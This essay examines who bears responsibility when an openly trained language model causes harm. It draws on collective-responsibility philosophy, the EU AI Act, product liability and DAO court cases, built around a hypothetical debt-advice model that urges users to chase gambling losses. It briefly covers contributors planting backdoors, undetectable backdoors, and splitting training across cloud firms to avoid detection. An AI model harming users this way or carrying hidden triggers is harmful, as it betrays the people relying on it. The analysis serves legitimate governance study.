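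List's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet nobody was legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List argues that the company itself can bear responsibility beyond that of its members.

A group can reach a decision that every member rejects. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires three conditions to hold. Each judge rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so each would find the defendant not liable. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so a court that votes on the conditions separately finds the defendant liable.

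The judges took part in a procedure for reaching a judgment, but a training run only combines its contributors' numbers. Unless they have some way to discuss and decide what the model should do, 70 contributors are more like the pedestrians than the ferry company.

Some philosophers also doubt that a group can be responsible when none of its members are. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that such conclusions are hasty.

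### Blame, answerability and repair

Someone can have a duty to explain and repair a harm without being to blame for it. For example, if a pipe bursts in a well-kept building, the landlord owes the tenant below an explanation and a new ceiling, even though nobody did anything wrong. Blame requires that someone caused the harm through a fault. Answerability is the duty to explain oneself to people entitled to ask. The duty to repair covers compensating the victims and fixing or withdrawing whatever harmed them.

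Suppose 70 contributors train a language model in an open run. The coordinator chooses the training text, scores updates by loss and keeps no copies of them. The releaser publishes the model after running the usual benchmarks, and a deployer builds it into a debt-advice service. When users mention gambling losses, the model encourages them to try to win the money back, and they lose \$7 million before the deployer notices. Nobody can tell whether a contributor planted this behaviour or it arose by accident.

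### A share for every contributor

Equal shares would cost each contributor \$100,000. Splitting the cost this way has some appeal, since the model would not exist without the contributors and some may have been paid. It also resembles practice in open-source software. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the policies of six projects and finds that four assign responsibility to "the contributor" but don't cover the case where an AI agent contributes with no human behind it. But a faulty line in a software project can usually be traced to the contributor who wrote it.

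*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) defends a stricter rule, under which everyone who helped cause a harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show otherwise. The rule is meant to prevent harm by giving people who know in advance that they will all be responsible a reason to watch one another.

Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. Cyclists may ride two abreast but not three, and in 1948 the Supreme Court held all three riders who had done so responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. Boats could moor three abreast but not four. In a 1931 case the court held only the fourth boat responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the other three.

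In the gambling case, most contributors are more like the three boats. They did the work they were given and could not inspect one another's data. But how much they could do depends on the design of the run. A contributor to Covenant-72B could have tested the whole model, while a participant in the Pluralis run could not.

A contributor whose leave-one-out value is zero may still be responsible. Similarly, List points out that people who knowingly vote for a decision may be responsible for it even if it passes by a wide margin. A better test is whether someone's action was a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to cause the result. If any two of three poisoned contributions would have planted the gambling advice, each of the three passes this test, because each is needed in a pair. To apply the test, however, an investigator has to know what the contributions were, and the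 coordinator kept no copies.

Floridi admits that his rule can be unfair, but replies that people should know about it before they take part. He also allows responsibility to vary with someone's ability to avoid the harm. This makes the rule fairer, but it moves most of the responsibility away from the contributors. They should still explain what software and data they used, and any who broke the rules can fairly be blamed. Charging all of them \$100,000 would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

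### The coordinator who set the rules

Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands is to make particular people responsible for how an organisation works. After a failure, investigators look for both individual mistakes and structural defects. Named overseers must then watch for such defects and correct them. If they neglect this, they can clearly be blamed for the neglect, however many people contributed to the next disaster.

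Much of the responsibility already falls on the coordinator. It, rather than the 70 contributors, chose a scoring rule that could not detect bad advice and discarded the updates that might have shown where the advice came from.

However, holding the coordinator responsible for everything would go too far. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use them, while users know how they will use a model but may not know its limitations. If one party is held fully responsible, it becomes liable for things it could neither know nor control. The coordinator in this case may be three researchers who had never heard of the debt-advice service. If they risked owing \$7 million, they might never organise a training run, and only large companies could afford to train models.

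If we describe the failure narrowly, as Thompson advises, the coordinator can be blamed for checking only the model's loss without being blamed for what users lost. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By those criteria, the coordinator bears a large part of the responsibility, but not all of it.

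The missing updates are harder to judge. If the coordinator deleted them to save storage, it was careless. If the contributors were hospitals and secure aggregation hid their updates to protect patients, the coordinator had a good reason for not having them. But it should then have tested the combined model more thoroughly, because it knew nobody could trace a problem later.

### The releaser and the deployer

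The releaser had the finished model and could have refused to publish it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, show formally why that power matters. They count someone as responsible for a yes-or-no outcome if that person could at some point have guaranteed the opposite. They prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a decision process always leaves someone responsible if and only if every possible course of events includes a point where one person can settle the outcome either way.

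In one of their examples, a dean can make a decision or pass it to a three-person committee that decides by majority vote. No committee member can guarantee a result alone, so none is responsible by this definition. The dean is always responsible, even after delegating the decision. A releaser who alone can publish the model is in the dean's position, however many people trained it. The releaser has less control if every contributor already has a copy of the weights, because any of them could publish the model too.

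But the releaser may not have known that anything was wrong. In another example from Naumov and Tao, Bob draws one of two straws without being able to tell which is short. It would be odd to hold him responsible for picking the wrong one. Unlike Bob, the releaser could have prevented the harm without knowing what was wrong, by withholding the model. By that standard, though, every releaser is responsible for every harm its model causes, because it could always have published nothing. The definition leaves out what the public would lose if nobody released a model.

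The releaser also risks being blamed simply because its name is on the model. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. AIhub compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The releaser's blame should depend on what reasonable testing would have found. Here, the bad advice appears in ordinary conversations about gambling, so a modest test of financial advice would probably have exposed it. If the advice had appeared only after a secret trigger that no practical test could find, the releaser would not be to blame for missing it. The releaser would still have to explain which tests it ran and whether it warned users that nobody could trace the contributions.

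The deployer, a debt-advice company, may be more at fault than the releaser. It knew that people with debts would use the service, and many of them were likely to mention gambling. It could have tested those conversations, and it could stop the harm fastest by switching the service off. The releaser could not test every use of a general-purpose model, but the deployer had no such excuse for neglecting debt advice.

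### A fund that pays without fault

None of this guarantees the victims their \$7 million. The coordinator may have no money, and disputes over fault can take years. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes or insurance. If 2,000 companies that deployed openly trained models each paid \$5,000 a year into a fund, it would collect \$10 million a year, enough to compensate everyone in this case. Hilbert cites the American vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards are paid through settlements, with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

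In later work on artificial agents, List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability for them. No one knows how to establish that a language model can act as a moral agent, so transferring liability through a fund or compulsory insurance is more practical.

However, a compensation fund could make the original problem worse. If it pays whenever investigators cannot find who was at fault, a project that destroys its records shifts its costs onto more careful projects. A saboteur also pays nothing. Victims may also want to know why a debt adviser told them to keep gambling, and a payment would not give them an explanation.

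The fund could charge more to projects that keep no records or do not test behaviour, and reclaim payments from anyone later found at fault. It would also need to investigate what went wrong. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals, partly because this made it harder to say which jobs needed to change. With these additions, a fund is the best of the four ways to repair the harm, but the coordinator, releaser and deployer should still be blamed for any mistakes of their own.

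### Joining a run that keeps no records

Contributors might be at fault before any harm occurs, by joining a run in which nobody will be able to trace the harm to its source. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study roughly the idea that when nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may still be responsible for that gap. In the gambling case this would mainly be the coordinator, but contributors who knew about the missing records also helped create the gap.

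Records make blame fairer. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that we can identify the parties involved without a full record, but that a full record lets us base each party's responsibility on what it actually caused. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which is about people working with AI, adds that provenance cannot determine who understands a judgment, endorses it and answers for it. In the debt advice case, even a perfect log of the training run would not show who should have tested the advice.

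Joining a training run that keeps no records is sometimes a fault, but usually a small one. How serious it is depends on what contributors knew, how capable the model was likely to be and whether there was a good reason to keep no records. A volunteer training a small experimental model bears little responsibility. Someone who supplies expensive processors for a large model meant for the public should at least ask how the project will investigate problems. They could also keep their own updates and publish a hash of each one.

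The contributor took the same risk whether or not the model turns out to be harmful, so the fault is the same and cannot justify a bill for \$100,000. It would be fairer to require a higher payment into the fund, or to exclude the contributor from later runs until they agree to keep records.

### Whether a leaderless network can answer

If there had been no coordinator, only a protocol that thousands of machines followed, the network could hardly have met List's conditions. It would have had a rule for averaging updates but no way to consider whether the result was harmful, and it might have had no way to withdraw the model.

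A network can explain its decisions and pay compensation if its members vote on changes, receive the results of behavioural tests and control a shared treasury. It then begins to resemble a company and could be held responsible as one. List proposes requiring powerful groups to show that they can be held responsible before they are licensed to operate. This would be hard to enforce against a network with no office, but a regulator could apply it to companies that deploy the network's models.

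List quotes a 1970 argument by the philosopher Virginia Held that if an organised group is responsible for failing to act, it does not follow that each member is, but if a random collection of people is responsible, each of them seems to be. Contributors who insist that they are not an organisation therefore do not protect themselves, because no organisation can then be held responsible in their place.

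The people who wrote the protocol may also be responsible. According to List, founders and institutional designers are among those who may bear individual responsibility for what a group does. If the protocol's writers leave the network afterwards, that does not undo their choices. If they released software that nobody could stop and that checked only loss, they should have to explain why.

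## Who the law holds responsible

The law often attaches duties to a role, such as publisher of a model, so that regulators have someone to question and injured people have someone to sue, no matter who caused the model's behaviour. Lawmakers were mostly thinking of companies that train their own models, so the rules fit some shared training projects badly.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, so a non-commercial hobby project may fall outside the Act.

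The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to models with several makers. If a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. If someone develops a model and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, that person, not the site, is the provider. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

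Covenant AI is clearly the provider of Covenant-72B on either reading, because it set the rules, chose the text and published the result. The 70 or more contributors are not providers. The provider is harder to identify in Teutonic, the competition that replaced Covenant-72B, because each winner trains and submits a complete model while the organisers run the contest. The organisers could be the provider, but so could the last winner if they publish the model independently, and that winner may be known only by a blockchain identity. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

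### How the duties depend on computation

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, and a large model that can only transcribe speech would not count. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

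By the six-operations rule used earlier, the training runs compare with the legal thresholds as follows:

| Model or threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's fine-tuning for chat | 6.4 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis run | 2.6 × 10²² |
| EU criterion for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B's main training | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin's planned run | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
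| California's definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B is at nearly five times the first EU threshold and one twenty-first of the second. An ordinary provider in that range must document how it trained and tested the model, and give information to companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents.

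Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level can be exempt from most of the ordinary duties. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The provider can't charge for access or restrict the model to research. A provider that meets these conditions still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training content, but not the technical documentation, the information for other companies or the EU representative.

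The Commission reasons that a model with public weights is already transparent. This argument is poor when applied to open training runs, because weights contain no record of who contributed what. The exemption waives the documentation of the training process and tests, and also the requirement to appoint a representative whom the authorities could contact. An open run with anonymous contributors can therefore have less paperwork than a company that trains a closed model of the same size by itself. The exemption does keep costs down for small projects, many of which could not afford a representative.

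At the twentyfold yearly growth Epoch AI estimated, an open training run could reach 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B, though Covenant-72B's size suggests that growth may already have slowed.

### Why fine-tuners and mergers usually escape

Someone who modifies another provider's model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission expects this only if the change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. As a rough guide, it considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

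Suppose that Covenant AI had published only the base model and an outside company had made the chat version. The threshold for the company to count as a provider would be a third of the original training compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The fine-tuning took 6.4 × 10²¹, about 1.3% of the original compute, so the company would have needed 25 times as much to reach the threshold. If the company couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, and the fine-tuning would still fall well below it. The company would therefore have no duties as the model's provider, even though it decided how the model behaves towards users.

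This gap does not arise for Covenant-72B because Covenant AI did its own fine-tuning, and the guidelines treat later work by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. But the gap shows that the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of its effect on behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 420,000 tokens, less than a millionth of Covenant-72B's training text. The European Commission says it set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy burden. Even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data.

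Merging takes a few operations per weight. For two models the size of Covenant-72B, that is roughly 10¹² operations, less than a hundred-billionth of the one-third threshold. But to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, the guidelines also count the training behind any weights that went into it. Suppose two models descend from a base that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the base counts once, their merge stays below 10²⁵, but if it counts once for each parent, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Counting it once makes more sense, since it was trained only once, but the guidelines don't specify which method to use, or whether inherited training counts towards the one-third test. The calculation also requires knowing the merge's ancestors, which are often undocumented.

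The debt-advice company in the earlier gambling example has a different role because it provides an AI system, which is a model together with the interface, instructions and other software around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found no clear, shared distinction between the two terms. The distinction can affect who is held responsible. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material, it blamed them rather than the underlying model, because parts of their own system had drawn out the behaviour. If the debt-advice company's instructions had encouraged users to win their money back, a court could similarly hold the company responsible and not the model's makers.

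### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and more centralised enforcement, but none of them changes who counts as a model's provider.

One of the amendments regulates behaviour directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those where such output is foreseeable and repeatable but the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives data cleaning and training the model to refuse as examples of safeguards. A regulator has to show only that the provider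 should have expected the output and did too little to prevent it, and does not need to know which contributor's data gave the model the ability. The same approach would suit many harms from shared models, though not a backdoor with a secret trigger, which nobody could foresee or repeat without the key.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order providers to fix or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

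The Commission seems likely to give most of its attention to the largest companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to back the full range of enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check what providers declare, such as computation and test results. An open training run would be a difficult place to start such checks, because even its coordinator may not know what each contributor did.

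A fine goes to the public budget. The guidelines also state that they do not affect other EU laws, including liability laws, so being the provider under the AI Act does not determine who must compensate a victim.

### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must make it national law by that date. Some are late, including Austria, where Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that parliament still had no government bill. Covenant-72B came out in March, so the older rules probably govern it.

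A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless or find out who introduced the defect. The directive does not allow the manufacturer's liability to be reduced when a third party, such as an anonymous contributor who planted the defect, helped cause the damage. It therefore passes the remedy test even when a project fails the tracing test, which is its greatest strength for shared training.

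Several businesses can be liable for the same damage. Suppose a health app recommends a dangerous dose and a user suffers an injury for which the damages are €300,000. The app's maker built it on another company's defective language model. Both companies are manufacturers, one of the app and the other of a component, so they are jointly liable. The user can claim the full €300,000 from either company, and the two can then argue over their shares, but if one is bankrupt, the other pays the full amount.

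The directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had released the model without any business purpose, the user could claim only from the app's maker, who would be liable for defects in the model as well as in the app. This gives companies a reason to test free models before using them. A firm that gives away a model to attract paying customers, or perhaps to raise the value of a token it owns, is less likely to qualify for the exclusion.

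Contributors' liability is uncertain. The directive does not count mere information as a product, which probably protects people who supply text or ratings. A company that sells an adapter looks much more like the maker of a component. Someone who contributes an update to an open training run is somewhere in between, because they are paid to produce a set of numbers that nobody buys or uses separately.

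A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. But this covers only evidence the defendant has, so a coordinator that never kept the training updates can't be made to disclose them. A second rule is more useful to the victim. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

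A manufacturer also has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. It would fit the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues well, but not ordinary bad advice, which simple tests can find.

The directive would not let the people who lost \$7 million to gambling recover their money. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that lost money is not on the list. A user who became clinically depressed could claim for the illness, but victims would have to rely on national law to recover the money, and would usually have to prove that somebody was at fault.

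A separate AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier, but the Commission withdrew its proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many companies contribute to one product. The Parliament is divided over whether to bring the rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who says "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" in rejecting the idea that liability holds back innovation.

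### American statutes

The main American laws on advanced models apply only to models trained with far more computation than any open run has used. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much computation to reach that threshold. Covered developers must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above \$500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is also aimed at the largest developers.

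Other statutes do not depend on computation. Texas prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. This law could apply to a contributor who planted such behaviour, if anyone could identify them and prove their intent.

The California law AB 316, in force since January 2026, is more useful to victims. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The law therefore rules out the excuse that Matthias's lift manufacturer would have wanted to make. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that others share the fault, so a contributor to an open run keeps most of their defences.

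Failing to predict a specific harm is a weak defence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the harm needs to be foreseeable only in kind, not in the exact way it came about. A coordinator that trains a chatbot on unchecked text may not expect the chatbot to encourage gambling, but harmful advice is an obvious possibility. They also cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

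California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify what duties developers have to the public. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If it wins on that ground, coordinators of open training runs could face similar claims about how they train models, not only about what they release.

### When a leaderless network is a partnership

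Some projects try to avoid having anyone in charge. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs on blockchain software, and its token holders vote on decisions. American courts have had to decide whether such a group can be sued and whether its members are personally liable.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO, which ran an unlicensed trading platform. The founders had transferred control of the platform from their company to the DAO and told its members that this would protect the business from regulators. The CFTC served its papers through the website's chat box and online forum. A federal court in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and could be sued. Nobody defended it, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay \$643,542 and shut down.

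That judgment was against the DAO itself, and the CFTC settled separately with the two founders. The CFTC had treated everyone who voted with their tokens as a member of the DAO. One of its commissioners objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance.

Other rulings go further towards personal liability. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of bZx, Ooki's predecessor, sued for negligence after a hacker stole about \$55 million. The judge found it plausible that holders of bZx's voting tokens were partners in a general partnership. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four large investors. The judge allowed the claims against three of the investors to proceed because they had allegedly helped run the business, which could make them partners, and dismissed the claims against the fourth. Both judges were deciding only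 whether the cases could continue, so they assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they mean to. Each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. If the 70 contributors in the gambling case were partners, a victim with a judgment could pursue any one of them, probably the richest or the easiest to find, for the full \$7 million instead of an equal share of \$100,000.

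Contributors to a run like Covenant-72B do not look much like partners. They receive tokens for their work but have no say over the data, the rules or the release. Partnership law does not presume that people paid for services are co-owners. Large token holders who vote on how a network operates are at greater risk, as are founders who keep control informally while describing the network as leaderless.

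These rulings discourage a network's members from voting on changes to its model, because voting exposes them to personal liability. Yet the network is better able to answer for the model if its members vote on changes and look at test results. Registering the network as a legal entity avoids this problem. Wyoming, for example, lets a non-profit network with at least 100 members register as an association that can own property and be sued, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Victims can then sue the association, but they can collect only what is in its treasury, so a legislature could require insurance in return for protecting members.

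### Proposals for downstream developers

The law covers people who modify published models even less well than it covers coordinators. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to close this gap.

Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring them to test modified models for new dangers and report incidents. This puts the duty on whoever made the change, but there are many such developers around the world, and some don't know enough about the original model to judge its risks. Governments could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications. That covers far fewer companies, but none of them can predict every modification, and strict rules might lead them to forbid useful ones. The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability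 law applies.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with guidance, and that any regulation of original developers include some duties to limit harmful modifications. They would reserve direct rules for downstream developers who could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible for models that people can modify only through a company's servers, because the company can refuse or reverse a change. It works less well for published weights, because the original developer's influence mostly ends at release. For those models, it is more practical to place duties directly on companies that put modified versions into products, since there are fewer of them than hobbyists and they are easier to find.

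A better test than the amount of computation would be whether the modifier changed the model's behaviour in a way that matters to users. Someone who removes a model's safety training or turns it into a medical adviser should have to test the result, even if the change took only an afternoon. The drawback is that a developer may not know whether a change in behaviour is significant until after the tests, whereas they can calculate the threshold of a third of the original computation before starting.

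### Who could stop a run

Regulators may also want to stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model. In today's open runs, somebody usually has the power to interrupt training. For example, Covenant AI could have stopped announcing which updates counted, Cloudflare could have closed the storage through which every update passed, and whoever controlled the flow of tokens could have stopped the payments. None of these steps would have been sure to end the training for good, because every contributor had a complete copy of the model and a determined group could have carried on elsewhere.

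Pluralis had more control over its own run. It kept the first and last layers on its own machines, so it could have halted training by switching those machines off, leaving contributors with only the middle of a model. Designers can build a dependable off-switch by splitting the layers this way, but contributors then have to trust the company that controls it.

A true peer-to-peer network would have no such switch. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that reorganise themselves and bring in replacements when a machine fails, so removing a few participants would not stop them. They report that developers of decentralised AI recognise this problem but have no clear solution. They are also concerned that such methods make it easier to split a run among several cloud companies to avoid attention, a practice called "compute structuring". If a run of 10²⁵ operations were divided equally among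 25 companies, each would see only 4 × 10²³, slightly fewer than were used to train Covenant-72B. The legal duties would stay the same because the AI Act's threshold applies to the total, but no single company would see that the run had passed it.

To detect distributed training, cloud companies could check who their customers are, monitor workloads for signs of it and share what they find. Kryś and colleagues think work on these measures is moving too slowly. The signs can also be hard to spot. Machines in the INTELLECT-1 run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a run's operators could deliberately vary the timing. Export controls on chips would still limit how much hardware a group could gather, since low-communication methods do not reduce the total computation needed.

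Early intervention may also be a mistake. Kryś and colleagues suggest that government action may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and society can defend itself against their misuse. Decentralised training could also make use of private data without collecting it and reduce the power of a few large companies. It had attracted about \$145 million in investment by mid-2025, mostly through identifiable start-ups with bank accounts, so for now ordinary company law applies to most of the key people involved.

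### Recalling published weights

The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but the recall is limited to what the provider can do. A provider that has published the weights can delete its own upload, warn users and release a corrected version. Hosting sites can find exact copies by their hashes and remove them, but many models lack the ancestry records needed to find fine-tuned and merged descendants.

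Kryś and colleagues note that running a model for large numbers of people still takes specialised hardware, usually in big data centres, where authorities could intervene. This is a real limit for the largest models but a weak one for a model like Covenant-72B, whose weights take up about 144 gigabytes at the usual precision and fit on one of the eight processors each contributor needed to join. Product liability has a similar limit. Januschewsky explains that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty or missing updates as long as it controls the software. A releaser can publish a repair for downloaded weights but can't make anyone install it, and courts have yet to decide whether that counts as control.
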